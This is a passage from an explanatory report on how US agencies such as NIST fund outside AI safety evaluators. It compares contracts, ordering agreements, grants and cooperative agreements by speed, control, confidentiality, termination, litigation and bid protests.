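As of August 14, NIST had not yet bought any tests. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *16.703 Basic ordering agreements*, such an agreement "is not a contract" and cannot promise future orders. It sets terms for work the agency expects to need but cannot yet describe or price exactly. The evaluator does not have to do the work until an order becomes binding, and the agreement specifies when that happens.

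Each order therefore takes additional time. The contracting officer must obtain competition and get the same approvals as for a separate contract. If the agency holds a competition for the order, it must also ensure that using the agreement does not disadvantage other bidders. Work normally cannot begin until the parties agree on a price. It can start sooner under a price ceiling, but only if the agreement provides for prompt pricing or the need is unusually urgent. These details come from the codified FAR, so an official should check them against the agency's current deviation.

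Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* lists only one order under SecureBio's agreement, the October 17 order worth about $331,800, or 11 percent of the ceiling. NIST may also have placed orders with the other four winners, or later ones with SecureBio. The October 17 order came 64 days after the agreements, but arranging it may have taken less time, because NIST may not have needed anything sooner.

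NIST's purchase of cybersecurity tasks from Analygence shows the advantage of having a contract in place. HigherGov lists the order's start date as September 1, 2025, more than six weeks before SecureBio's. The order was much larger than SecureBio's, but NIST could place it under a standing contract whose holders had already won one competition.

### Grants and cooperative agreements

A grant competition has many of the same steps. Program staff write a funding notice, researchers apply, expert reviewers score the applications and officials choose among them. The grants office then checks the budget and whether the applicant can manage federal money. For a cooperative agreement, the agency and the applicant must also agree on what the agency's staff will do. A university may then have to hire researchers before it can start, which further delays the first result.

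The legally required minimum application period can be longer for a grant than for a commercial purchase. The 2024 version of the White House budget office's government-wide grant rules generally calls for at least 60 days, and requires at least 30 unless the circumstances are urgent. A 2025 executive order on grant oversight also added reviews by senior appointees.

The small-business figures come from GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2022), which covers two programs that fund research through contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. Agencies report the dates for each award, but GAO combines the three instruments in its results for each agency. These results are therefore only a rough guide to how long a grant takes, and cannot show whether cooperative agreements take longer.

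In fiscal year 2021, NIST took a median of 114 days from the application deadline to the award, across 17 awards. Most of that time seems to have gone into reviewing applications, because NIST's median time to notify winners was 91 days. NOAA's median time to award was 169 days across 55 awards. The National Science Foundation took 232 days, but the programs' rules gave it far longer than NIST or NOAA to decide.

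NIST's figure of 114 days for these small-business awards equals the time between the first chemical and biological notice and the five agreements, but the two periods start at different points. Adding a 60-day application period to NIST's figure gives about 174 days from notice to award. The order with SecureBio came 178 days after the first notice, so on this rough comparison, the two routes took almost the same time to reach a binding award.

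The comparison is imperfect because the small-business awards date from 2021, many of them paid only for early feasibility work, and the timing of SecureBio's order depended on when NIST wanted work done. Still, comparing only the 58 days NIST took to choose its five evaluators with the 114-day median would wrongly suggest that the purchase was twice as fast.

### Whether grants are faster

The clearest evidence that grants are not faster than contracts comes from NOAA, which switched its small-business research program from contracts to grants. After the switch, it became much worse at notifying winners on time in fiscal year 2019, and it fell behind in issuing awards the next year. NOAA officials told GAO that more companies were applying and that applicants answered some items inconsistently.

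The switch did not bring the quick improvement that an official might expect from a simpler instrument, but this does not prove that grants are inherently slower. Growing demand and an unfamiliar process could have caused the problems, and NOAA's record on issuing awards improved by 22 percentage points in fiscal year 2021.

Grants look faster when judged by agencies' internal deadlines. For fiscal year 2017, NOAA wanted requests for contracts worth between $1.5 million and $10 million by January 23, but accepted grant actions until July 7. It expected to commit the money for both in late September. That left about eight months for a large contract and less than three for a grant.

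The July grant deadline probably came late in the process, though. NOAA wanted final plans for all its grants and cooperative agreements by February 17, and program staff may have run much of the competition between then and July. The July deadline also applied to simplified and commercial purchases of $15,000 to $150,000.

The Interior Business Center, which handles awards for other agencies, has a similar schedule. It asks for new contracts worth between $150,000 and $10 million by March 15, grants by May 15 and simplified purchases by June 15. A grant therefore needs two months less lead time than a full contract, but a month more than a simplified purchase.

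The type of contract can affect timing as much as the choice between a contract and a grant. Some research contracts repay the contractor's allowable costs instead of setting a fixed price. GAO found that agencies in the small-business programs issued fewer than half of these contracts on time between fiscal years 2016 and 2021. An evaluator that cannot predict how long a new kind of test will take may want this type of contract, in which case a grant would look faster. If the evaluator can quote a fixed price for each task, it can avoid this source of delay.

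A grant could be much faster if the agency can fund one named recipient without a competition. The 1977 Act only encourages competition for assistance, but an agency's own rules may require a competition or a justification for not holding one. An official should therefore check whether the grant needs a competition before promising a start date.

### How quickly work can switch to a new model

An award that starts quickly can still be slow to change. If an agency wants to know within two weeks whether a newly released model makes it easier to produce a chemical weapon, the ordinary routes to a new award will probably all be too slow, so the agency has to depend on what it already has in place.

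A contract that lets the agency name models during the year and sets a response time works best for this. The agency can then add a model within those terms without a new competition. Under *FAR Overhaul*, a change within the scope and terms of an existing contract is not a new "contract action" that the agency must advertise. NIST wanted similar speed from its hosting supplier.

A standing contract that requires a separate order for each job is slower. The agency does not have to publish advance notice of an order, but the Commerce Department still allowed 30 to 60 days to place an order. The order would therefore miss the two-week deadline unless the contracting office moved unusually fast.

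Basic ordering agreements can be even slower, because their orders do not get the same exemption from advance notice. For larger orders that are not for research, the rewritten FAR generally allows 30 days from the notice for responses. This period can fall to 10 days or rise to 40 if a trade agreement applies. NIST classified its chemical and biological testing as commercial, so it could argue that the more flexible rules for commercial services apply to its orders. It would still have to obtain competition and agree on a price.

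With a grant, the researchers decide whether to switch to the new model. A university studying chemical risks might add it on the day of its release if its research plan and budget allowed. But the university might be halfway through comparing five older models and not want to start again. The agency cannot order the test, so if the university declines, the agency has to buy the test elsewhere.

A cooperative agreement makes it easier for agency scientists to suggest the new model and help with the work, but regular requests like this would make the award look like a purchase.

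An agency that expects urgent requests should therefore put a contract in place before it needs one, even if a grant would start sooner. If NIST had waited for a worrying model before beginning its chemical and biological purchase, and the purchase had taken just as long, SecureBio would have received its order almost six months after the model appeared.

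## Comparing what a US agency controls under each instrument

Suppose a developer offers NIST's testing center ten days of access to an unreleased model. The center already funds an outside evaluator that can test for the relevant risks. It wants the evaluator to start on the first morning, report on the tenth day and tell nobody else what it finds. A well-drafted contract lets the center require all of this, whereas under a grant or a cooperative agreement the center depends largely on the evaluator's goodwill.

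| What the agency wants | Procurement contract | Cooperative agreement | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing starts on day one | Can require it if the contract lets the agency name models and sets a response time | Can require it only if the agreement gives the agency that choice | Can only ask |
| A new task on day three | Can order it under some contracts, but must negotiate it under others | Agency scientists can write and run it as their share of the work | Can only suggest it |
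| A report on day ten | Can set the date and contents | Can agree on a date that the joint research needs | Usually waits for the next progress report |
| Secrecy about the findings | Can require it | Can require it only for information the agency could itself withhold | Same as a cooperative agreement |
| No staff with ties to the developer | Can require it | Can require it if the terms provide for it | Same as a cooperative agreement |
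| Testing stops on day four | Can stop it in the government's interest, but pays for work done | Needs a ground in the terms, or a breach by the evaluator | Same as a cooperative agreement |

### Ordering and changing the tests

Under a procurement contract, the agency writes the statement of work and the evaluator has to perform it. If the contract lets the agency name models during the year, the agency can require the evaluator to test the unreleased model by naming it.

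Changing the tests once they have started can be harder. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard changes clause for fixed-price services, 52.243-1, the contracting officer can revise the description of the services by written order, within the general scope of the contract. The evaluator must keep working while the two sides settle any change in price. But under the standard clause for commercial services, 52.212-4, both parties must agree to any change in writing. NIST bought its chemical and biological testing as a commercial service, so it probably could not force an evaluator to add a task that the order left out. It would do better to buy spare capacity at the start, such as 20 extra tasks on any model it names.

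(Both clause numbers come from the codified regulation, and the rewritten version may differ.)

A grant pays for the recipient's own plan. Under the federal grant rules (2 CFR 200.308), a university must get the agency's approval before it changes the project's scope or replaces a key researcher named in the award. The agency can refuse a change that the university wants, but the section gives it no power to impose one.

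A cooperative agreement gives the agency the role in the work that its terms describe. If the terms provide for joint testing, the center's engineers could run the shared tests on the unreleased model while the university's team continued its study. This is probably the best use of a cooperative agreement during the ten days, because the center does the urgent work itself.

### Judging the results and enforcing deadlines

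An agency can inspect what it buys under a contract. Under the commercial clause, it can make the evaluator redo, at no extra cost, work that does not meet the contract's requirements. If redoing the work is impossible, the agency can seek a lower price.

In the ten-day example, the evaluator could not redo the tests once the developer had withdrawn the model, and a lower price would not help the center learn whether the model was dangerous. The contract should therefore define a valid test run and require the evaluator to hand over its logs every day, so that the center can find mistakes while it still has access to the model.

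The type of contract also affects who pays for mistakes. NIST pays for labor by the hour under its order for cybersecurity tasks. Under the usual terms for such orders, the government also pays for hours spent on corrections, minus the profit portion of the hourly rate.

The agency can reject only work that falls short of the contract. An inconclusive result is not a defect if the evaluator ran the tests properly. An evaluator that misses the deadline because the developer cut off access is not normally in default either. If the delay is the evaluator's fault, the agency can end the contract for default. According to Girovasi's *Assistance and Acquisition*, a comparison written for contracting staff, the government is then not liable for the cost of undelivered work and can recover money it has already advanced.

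Grants have no comparable step in which the agency accepts or rejects the work. Section 200.301, reprinted by the community development association NCDA (2025), requires the agency to measure the recipient's performance to show whether the program is meeting its goals. The agency normally collects performance reports one to four times a year, so a report on day ten would be unusual.

If the recipient breaks the award's terms, section 200.339 lets the agency withhold payments, refuse to cover particular costs, or suspend or end the award. A university that carefully carries out its approved study has not broken the terms, even if the study fails to answer the agency's question. *Federal Assistance* explains that the government must pay a recipient that does what it promised and incurs allowable costs.

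The rules for grants also cover cooperative agreements. Agency scientists who work on the tests will see problems sooner than they would under a grant, but they still cannot reject the results as defective.

### Keeping findings confidential

A developer might let the government see an unreleased model only if the findings stay secret. Under a contract, the agency can bar the evaluator from publishing or discussing the results without permission, and can require it to use secure computers and named staff.

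An agency's power to restrict disclosure is much narrower under a grant or cooperative agreement. Section 200.338 generally prevents an agency from restricting public access to a recipient's records about the award, except for sensitive information that the agency could have withheld under the Freedom of Information Act if the records had been its own. That law protects trade secrets and confidential business information, so the agency could probably require a university to protect details of the developer's model. Suppressing the university's general finding that a testing method does not work would be harder to justify.

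The developer could instead give the university access under a confidentiality agreement between the two of them. The university would then be accepting the restriction in exchange for access, rather than having the agency impose it. Many universities would want the right to publish after a fixed delay, which might suit a developer that needs secrecy only until the model's release.

In May 2026, the White House budget office (OMB) proposed a new version of the grant rules. The *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) would add confidential business information to the material that recipients must protect with reasonable cybersecurity measures. This change would give developers some reassurance but would not give the agency a general right to approve publications.

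### Evaluators that also work for developers

Many people who can test advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. Before awarding a contract, the contracting officer must look for organizational conflicts of interest and avoid, neutralize or mitigate any significant ones. An evaluator that earns much of its income from the developer might test the model less rigorously. One that writes the government's test could later help developers prepare for it. An evaluator could also learn about a model's weaknesses during the ten days and use that knowledge in paid work for a rival developer.

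The contracting officer can deal with these risks by excluding a bidder, keeping certain staff off the work or barring the evaluator from advising developers on the test for a set time. But strict exclusions could leave the agency with evaluators who have never worked with an advanced model.

The grant rules rely more on disclosure. Section 200.112 requires agencies to have conflict-of-interest policies and recipients to disclose potential conflicts in writing. An agency can add stricter conditions when it makes the award. If it adds none and then learns on day one that the university's lead researcher advises the developer, it can ask the researcher to step aside but may have no award term that requires the researcher to do so.

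### Using what the evaluator produces

An agency can usually use the results of work it funds under any of the three instruments. Section 200.315 lets a grant recipient own the copyright in its work, but gives the government rights to the data and a free license to use the work for federal purposes. Under a contract, the agency's rights depend on the data clause. An agency that wants a private test should agree with the evaluator before the award on whether the evaluator can reuse or sell the questions.

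### Ending an award

An agency can end a contract "for convenience" when doing so is in the government's interest, even if the evaluator has done nothing wrong. Girovasi notes that this takes only the contracting officer's signature. The government then pays for completed work and reasonable costs of stopping, such as severance pay and settlements with subcontractors. If the developer withdrew its offer on day two, the center could end the order that day at a fairly predictable cost.

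The current grant rule, eCFR's *§ 200.340 Termination*, allows an agency to end an award if the recipient breaks its terms or if both sides agree. An agency can also end an award on grounds set out in the award's own terms. To the extent the law allows, these can include that the award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The award must state every ground for termination clearly and unambiguously.

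Unlike a contractor, the recipient of a grant or cooperative agreement can end it by sending the agency written notice with its reasons. A university that disliked the developer's conditions could therefore leave within days, whereas a contractor that did the same would be in default.

The Trump administration has tried to make grants as easy to end as contracts. In August 2025, *EO 14332-Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Trump, 2025) required agencies to put a termination-for-convenience clause in all discretionary grants, which are grants where the agency chooses the recipients rather than a law entitling someone to the money. The order also required senior officials to review and approve these grants.

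How much this changes is disputed. The law firm Crowell & Moring argued in *Grant Slam* (2025) that the order is effectively an admission that most existing grants did not allow the government to end them for these reasons. OMB says the existing "agency priorities" wording already gave agencies similar power, and that its new rule would make the power clearer. Much depends on the terms of each award, since the current rule lets an agency use only the grounds stated in the award.

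OMB's proposed rule would carry out the order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), an agency could end an award whenever it found that doing so was in its interest, and could suspend work on the same basis. Agencies would have to include both powers in their awards, with some exceptions. OMB modeled the powers on procurement and cited the acquisition regulation's convenience clauses, including 52.249-2, as precedents.

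OMB's proposed grants rule is not in force. OMB wanted to finish it by October 1, 2026, but a funding law signed on September 2 bars it from issuing this rule or a similar one through December 11, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). In mid-November, AIBS, a biologists' association, was still urging scientists to request an extension (*Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, 2026). In the meantime, the existing rules apply, and agencies can still end grants on the grounds in each grant's current terms.

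If OMB finalizes the rule, an evaluator will have much less security under a grant than before, but the agency still will not be able to order a particular test. An official who wants control over the ten days would gain only the power to stop the university's work.

### Payment, profit and freedom to publish

Evaluators may prefer one instrument over another because of when they get paid. A small nonprofit may have to rent computers and hire specialists before it can run any tests, but under a contract it would normally get paid only after delivering the work. The government would owe interest if it took more than 30 days to pay a proper invoice.

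Grant recipients normally get advances if they have adequate financial systems and spend the money soon after receiving it. Under the 2025 executive order, recipients would need the agency's permission to draw general grant funds and would have to explain each request in writing, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Executive Order Requires Enhanced Oversight* (2025). OMB's proposed rule would also require written justifications once agencies had suitable systems.

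A contractor can usually earn a profit. Under a fixed-price contract, it keeps the savings if the tests cost less than expected and bears the loss if they cost more. The risk of loss is serious for a new kind of test, because the contractor may not know how many runs it will need.

A grant recipient generally cannot keep a profit unless the award allows it. It can recover allowable costs, which must be necessary, reasonable and properly charged to the project. A nonprofit that has not negotiated an overhead rate with the government can charge a standard 15 percent of certain direct costs for overhead. The recipient must keep records showing that each cost belongs to the grant, and it may have to repay money spent on anything else.

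One kind of grant, the fixed amount award, works more like a fixed price. A recipient that completes the required activities can keep any unspent money, according to the copy of the rules at CustomsMobile. OMB has proposed barring recipients from using fixed amount awards when they pass grant money on to other organizations.

The freedom to publish is often a grant's main attraction for a university, since academic careers depend on published work. OMB's proposed rule would leave that freedom in place. However, recipients could not spend federal funds on publication costs unless a statute or the agency required it, according to SIOP's *Office of Management and Budget Releases Proposed Rule on Federal Financial Assistance*. A university testing team might then need other funding to pay journal fees.

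### Whether an evaluator can sue on a grant

If an agency refuses to pay for completed tests, a contractor can submit a claim to the contracting officer and then take the dispute to an agency appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims. The law that created this procedure covers procurement contracts but not ordinary grants.

A grant recipient that sues the United States for money usually has to rely on the Tucker Act, which allows certain claims of this kind. The government is otherwise generally immune from such suits, as Dorsey & Whitney's *Contract and Grant Terminations* (2025) explains. The Act covers claims based on a contract with the government, so the recipient has to show that its grant is a contract.

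In *Thermalon Industries v. United States* (1995), the Court of Federal Claims found that a company's research grant from the National Science Foundation had the ordinary elements of a contract, because the company had promised to do the research and the agency had promised to pay. The 1977 Act did not prevent that finding, since it distinguishes grants from procurement contracts but does not address whether a grant is some other kind of contract.

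The Federal Circuit took a similarly broad view in *Trauma Service Group v. United States* (1997), which concerned a memorandum of agreement between a medical practice and a military hospital. It held that an agreement can be a contract under the Tucker Act whatever its title, but that it needs an offer and acceptance, consideration (something given by each side in exchange), and an official with authority to bind the government. The practice lost its claim, but the test has been important in grant cases ever since.

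Consideration is the difficult part. After Hurricane Katrina, St. Bernard Parish in Louisiana made a cooperative agreement with the federal Natural Resources Conservation Service to clear debris from a bayou. The Service agreed to pay all the actual costs of approved work. The parish paid its contractor nearly twice what the Service had authorized, then sued for the difference.

The Court of Federal Claims dismissed the case, according to the law firm Wiley's *Court of Federal Claims Finds No Jurisdiction to Hear Cooperative Agreement Breach* (2017). The parish argued that a cleaner bayou would save the government money in future floods, but the court found that the government had received no direct benefit, so there was no consideration and no contract. It also held that the agreement did not contemplate damages for nonpayment. The Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2019 because the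 parish had not first used the Agriculture Department's own appeals process, so it did not decide whether there was consideration.

*Thermalon* is better reasoned, because a promise to do research is something given in exchange for money even if the government has no use for the results. The reasoning in *St. Bernard Parish* is also awkward for properly classified grants, because the more carefully an agency records that it is not buying something for its own use, the more evidence it has to argue later that the grant was never a contract.

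An evaluator could reply that the 1977 Act concerns only the agency's main purpose, so a proper grant can still give the government some smaller direct benefit. Reports to the agency and the license to use the results are plausible examples. It would help if the award stated what the evaluator promises in return for the money, and that the agency must pay allowable costs.

Even a grant that counts as a contract gives its recipient less protection than a procurement contract would. In a 1985 grant case, the Supreme Court refused to apply the usual rule that a court reads an ambiguous agreement against the party that drafted it. *Federal Assistance* adds that courts are reluctant to infer extra promises from how the parties to a grant behave. Suppose an agency scientist calls a university and asks it to test the unreleased model, and the work costs $80,000 more than the grant allows. The university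 would probably have trouble recovering that money, so it should get a written amendment before it starts.

### How the mass terminations changed the picture

In 2025 the Trump administration ended billions of dollars in grants, often because they did not fit its priorities. Recipients mostly sued in federal district courts, which can set aside unlawful agency decisions and order an agency to reverse them. The administration argued that the lawsuits were contract disputes and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

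Recipients had a practical reason to resist, because the Court of Federal Claims can award money but cannot restore funding or block a termination (Blank Rome, *Supreme Court Lifts Restraining Order on Grant Terminations*). An evaluator that wins there might recover its costs long after its testing team has left for other jobs.

The Supreme Court first sided with the administration in April 2025, in *Department of Education v. California*. In a brief emergency order, it concluded that certain claims over canceled teacher-training grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. It returned to the question that August, in a case researchers brought over grants that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had canceled.

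The justices divided three ways in the NIH case. Four would have let the district court hear everything, according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Stays District Court Order Vacating NIH Grant Terminations*. Four thought the whole case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who cast the deciding vote, concluded that a district court can review the guidance that led an agency to cancel grants, but that only the Court of Federal Claims can hear challenges to the cancellations. Blank Rome's *Where Grant Litigation Stands After Supreme Court's Jurisdictional Ruling* notes that this controlling position conflicted with the views of the other eight justices.

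An evaluator could need two lawsuits because of this split. If NIST adopted a policy against funding a certain kind of AI safety research and canceled a university's grant under it, the university would challenge the policy in one court and seek its money in another, and it might not be able to do both at once. The law firm MSLaw warned that 28 U.S.C. 1500 restricts the Court of Federal Claims when a related case is pending elsewhere, and that the NIH plaintiffs would in practice have to withdraw their existing claims before suing there.

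Lower courts have not settled on one approach since then. In March 2026, the First Circuit found that the administration's 2025 pause on grant funding was "arbitrary and capricious", but ruled that the district court could not order the government to pay the states the withheld money. The First Circuit pointed states with terminated grants toward the Court of Federal Claims, though that court might be unable to repair the harm, according to Feldesman's *Another Federal Court Kicks Grant Terminations to Court of Federal Claims* (2026). In another case, described in Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026), the D.C. Circuit told a district court to leave the Tucker Act question "for another day" if it could dispose of the case as moot.

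The D.C. Circuit was more favorable to recipients in the largest of these disputes. EPA had canceled grants that Climate United Fund and other nonprofits were going to use to finance clean energy projects. On August 4, 2026, the court upheld, 6–4, a preliminary order that stopped EPA from ending the awards while the case continued. The nonprofits had argued that EPA lacked authority under federal law to cancel funding that Congress had allowed it to commit, not that EPA had broken an agreement.

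On November 2, the administration asked the Supreme Court to review that decision. ABC News' *Trump wants the Supreme Court to let his EPA cancel billions* (2026) put the amount at stake at $16 billion. As of December 3, the Court had not decided whether to take the case, according to Johansson's *EPA climate grants* (2026). The nonprofits had won in the appeals court and their awards remained protected from termination, but they could not spend the money because a separate agreement kept it frozen.

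On November 16, the Supreme Court declined to hear another dispute, over canceled grants to University of California researchers (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*, 2026). The refusal did not decide the legal question, so the Climate United petition is now the more likely route to a full ruling.

The administration's argument in these cases is hard to reconcile with the government's position in *St. Bernard Parish* that a cooperative agreement was not a contract. If courts accepted both, a university with a canceled testing grant could lose in the district court because its claim was contractual, and then lose in the Court of Federal Claims because it had no contract. The university would have a good response, since the Supreme Court's 2025 orders sent claims like this to the Court of Federal Claims on the basis that they were contractual. But both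 were emergency orders about where such claims probably belong, and neither settled what counts as consideration for a grant.

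## How a wrong choice is challenged and corrected in the United States

The recipients in the termination cases were trying to keep grants they already had. A rival that thinks the agency should never have used a grant usually has much less time to bring a challenge.

Suppose NIST offers a $4 million cooperative agreement, open only to universities and nonprofits, to build a benchmark that its testing center needs for measuring AI models' hacking skills. A company that builds such benchmarks thinks NIST should buy the work under a contract, which the company could bid for. The company can file a bid protest with GAO or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Either way, it should act before applications close.

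### Complaining to GAO in time

GAO hears protests under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, which covers the award of contracts, so an unsuccessful grant applicant cannot ask GAO to decide whether the agency scored the applications fairly. But GAO will hear a timely complaint that an agency is using a grant or cooperative agreement where the 1977 Act requires a contract, because agencies could otherwise avoid the procurement rules by mislabeling contracts.

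GAO strictly enforces the deadline for challenging an agency's choice of instrument. In *Tactical Solutions International, Inc* (2020), a small business had applied for a State Department cooperative agreement to improve security and access to justice in Syria. Applications closed on January 24, 2020. The company learned in April that it had lost, and it protested on May 15, arguing that the department was really acquiring services for the government's direct benefit. GAO did not consider this argument because the protest was late. The funding notice had said that the awards would be cooperative agreements, so the company should have objected by January 24.

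Sprint made the same mistake in the 1990s, after the National Science Foundation (NSF) chose its competitor MCI to provide a high-speed backbone for NSF's research network. In GAO's *Sprint Communications Company, L.P.* (1994), Sprint admitted that it was too late to object to the use of a cooperative agreement, and argued instead that the award broke the law authorizing the network upgrade and that someone involved in the evaluation had a conflict of interest. GAO dismissed both complaints because neither was about whether NSF should have used a contract. Before 1984, GAO had been willing to consider conflicts of interest in assistance awards, but it concluded that the 1984 Act had given it a firmer, though narrower, authority over protests.

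The deadline means an evaluator must accuse the agency of breaking the law before it knows whether it would have won. In *GAO Affirms No Jurisdiction over Post-Award Cooperative Agreement Challenges* (2020), the law firm Wiley nevertheless recommends objecting before applying, to preserve any chance of protesting the award later. If the agency gives a grant to one evaluator without publishing a notice, there is no closing date, so a rival must meet GAO's usual deadline of ten days after it learned, or should have learned, of the problem.

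A complaint also needs some evidence. In *Resource Development Program & Services, Inc* (1989), GAO dismissed a protest over a Commerce Department business center because the protester had not made even a "threshold showing" that the department should have used a contract. The benchmark company could meet that standard by citing a sentence in NIST's notice that describes what its testing center needs, or an earlier NIST contract for similar work.

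GAO's authority is also limited to awards made by federal agencies. A nonprofit association of food regulators used money from a Food and Drug Administration cooperative agreement to hire an information technology firm, and a losing bidder protested. GAO could not hear the protest because the association had run the competition itself, according to PubKGroup's *Non-Profit Awarded Contract Funded With Federal Money*. If a university with a NIST award hired a company to run its tests, GAO probably could not hear a protest from that company's competitors either.

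### Suing in the Court of Federal Claims

By 1996, companies could take complaints about federal purchasing to four forums outside the agency. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2025) describes how Congress simplified this system by giving the Court of Federal Claims broad power over bid protests and letting the district courts' matching power expire on January 1, 2001.

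The court has jurisdiction over procurements, so it has to classify a disputed award before it knows whether it can hear the case. In *Hymas*, the case about farming on wildlife refuges, the Federal Circuit found that the law let the agency make cooperative agreements, that these agreements qualified, and that the trial court could not review cooperative agreements. It therefore ordered the trial court to dismiss the case.

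The benchmark company's case therefore depends almost entirely on classification. The company will probably win if the judge decides that NIST is buying a benchmark, because NIST did not follow the procurement rules. If the judge decides that the award is a genuine cooperative agreement, the case ends, even if NIST chose the recipient unfairly. Feldesman lists three challenges to awards to intermediaries that succeeded before the *Hymas* appeal: the HUD case, the *Hymas* trial and *360Training.com v. United States* (2012).

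Since *Blue & Gold Fleet v. United States* (2007), a bidder that could have objected to an obvious error in a solicitation before bidding closed, but did not, generally cannot get around GAO's deadline by raising the error later in the Court of Federal Claims.

An agency that uses an "other transaction" instead of a grant or contract may still face a protest. In a case filed in 2024, a Court of Federal Claims judge ruled that the court can generally hear protests over other transactions made under two defense statutes. NIST's power to use other transactions comes from a different law, so the ruling doesn't settle whether NIST's agreements can be protested, but it suggests they might be.

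### Companies that did not bid

The court hears protests only from an "interested party", so a company with a good argument about the 1977 Act must also qualify as one. The Federal Circuit considered who qualifies in a case brought by Percipient.ai, which sells AI software that interprets images.

In 2020 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency invited bids for a system to collect, store and interpret images. Percipient did not bid. After CACI won the contract in January 2021, Percipient asked it to consider using Percipient's software. CACI tested the product and found it inferior to technology the agency already had. Two years after the award, Percipient sued, claiming that the agency had ignored a legal duty to prefer commercial products.

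The Federal Circuit ruled against Percipient seven to four in August 2025. The majority opinion, quoted by Fed Circuit Blog (2025), limits protests to "an actual or prospective bidder or offeror" with a direct economic interest in the award. The dissenters would have let a company sue if the violation it complained of directly affected its economic interests. On January 12, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States* (2026).

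A company that did not bid can still be a prospective bidder if it shows that it was ready to compete. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, in *Supreme Court Leaves “Interested Party” Limits Intact in Percipient.ai*, expects companies that cannot plausibly show this to have difficulty. The benchmark company has a fairly good case, since NIST's own rules kept it from applying and it wants to bid for the contract that it says NIST should have offered. Its case would be stronger if it filed before the deadline and included evidence of its staff, its earlier benchmarks and the price it would have charged.

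A software firm that only hoped to sell its testing tools to the winning university would be much closer to Percipient's position and would probably lose.

*Percipient.ai* did not involve a grant, so the court did not say how its rule applies when an agency never invites bids because it has classified a purchase as assistance. A company in that situation can argue that it would have bid if the agency had not made that mistake. If courts rejected that argument, an agency could defeat most challenges by restricting who may apply.

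### Attacking a research agreement as a disguised purchase

Before 2001, a rival could also sue in federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unlawful agency decisions. Chem Service, which sold chemical samples of known purity for calibrating laboratory instruments, sued EPA this way.

In 1989 EPA hired NSI under a competitively awarded contract to make, test and distribute such samples. In 1991 an EPA laboratory in Cincinnati signed a CRADA that let NSI produce more samples and sell them, with EPA receiving a share of the proceeds. Chem Service argued that the agreement involved no new research and was really a procurement.

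The district court dismissed *Chem Service, Inc. v. Environmental Monitoring Systems Laboratory-Cincinnati*, reasoning that Congress had created cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) to move technology from federal laboratories into industry, not to protect individual competitors. The Third Circuit disagreed in 1993. Because the legal definition of a CRADA excludes procurement contracts, the court concluded that Congress did not want laboratories to use CRADAs to get around procurement law. It held that companies that might have bid for the work could object.

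The court did not decide whether NSI's CRADA was a purchase. It sent that question back to the district court, noting that the 1989 contract and the CRADA had similar purposes and requirements.

One of the five evaluators from NIST's chemical and biological purchase could similarly argue that NIST had used its CRADA with Scale AI to obtain work on chemistry tests that it would otherwise have bought. This argument would not fail just because NIST paid Scale nothing, since EPA could not pay NSI under a CRADA either. But NIST has a better answer than EPA had, because writing and trying out a new benchmark looks like research, whereas Chem Service said that NSI was using existing methods.

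A rival with this complaint would now probably have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. In *Validata Chemical Services v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2016), a company that had lost a subcontract on an Energy Department cleanup project sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The company and the government both told the judge that the district court could hear the case, but the judge disagreed and transferred it to the Court of Federal Claims. After *Percipient.ai*, a firm that competes only for subcontracts might find that neither court will hear its case.

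A rival may still be able to sue in district court if it accepts that an award is a genuine grant but argues that the agency broke the law in choosing the recipient. Recent disputes over canceled grants have made it harder to predict which court will take such a case. Morgan Lewis reported in July 2026 that an Illinois federal court had kept a challenge to grant terminations, but a recipient's claim that its grant should not have been terminated differs from a rival's claim that it should have received one.

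### How long a protest delays the work

GAO must decide a protest within 100 days, and it did so in every case in fiscal year 2025, according to its annual report to Congress (GAO, 2025). Until GAO decides, an automatic stay generally prevents the agency from awarding the contract or, if the contract has already been awarded, from letting work begin.

The outcome is less clear when the agency insists that it is not awarding a contract. NIST might argue that the stay does not apply and go ahead with its cooperative agreement. The benchmark company would then have to ask a court for an order to stop it. To get a preliminary order, the company would have to persuade the judge that it was likely to win, that it would suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of interests and the public interest favored a pause.

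Suppose NIST waits for GAO to rule. If applications are due on April 30 and the company protests on April 20, GAO has until July 29 to decide. If GAO upholds the protest, NIST has to start a purchase. Its chemical and biological purchase took 178 days from the first notice to SecureBio's order. At that pace, NIST would place its first order on about January 23, nine months after the protest. NIST could save up to 100 of those days by admitting the mistake when the protest arrives.

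An agency can override the stay if it finds in writing that going ahead is in the country's best interests, or that urgent and compelling circumstances won't let it wait. A testing center might say this about a dangerous new model. But the company can challenge the override in the Court of Federal Claims, which can act quickly. In a dispute over a warehouse for the national stockpile of medicines, the General Services Administration overrode a stay on December 7, 2023. The incumbent operator sued six days later, and the judge ruled for the operator on December 21.

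The Federal Circuit upheld that decision in *Life Science Logistics, LLC v. United States* (2026). It held that a protester only has to show that the override was arbitrary, without also meeting the tests for a preliminary order. A testing center would therefore need specific reasons for its urgency, such as a release date and the fact that no one else could do the test.

The 100-day limit applies to each protest separately, so the total delay can last longer, as it did in the same dispute. The agency first awarded the warehouse contract in August 2022. After repeated protests and new awards, GAO was still ruling against the agency in February 2024. The incumbent continued to store the medicines under an extension, but an agency commissioning its first hacking benchmark would have no incumbent to rely on.

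### What a successful protester gets

GAO can recommend that an agency cancel an award, hold a proper competition and repay the protester's costs. Agencies usually comply, although HUD did not. In fiscal year 2025, GAO upheld 53 of the 380 protests it decided on the merits, or 14 percent. Many agencies take corrective action before GAO rules, so a larger share of protesters, 52 percent, got some relief from either the agency or GAO. GAO calls this share the "effectiveness rate".

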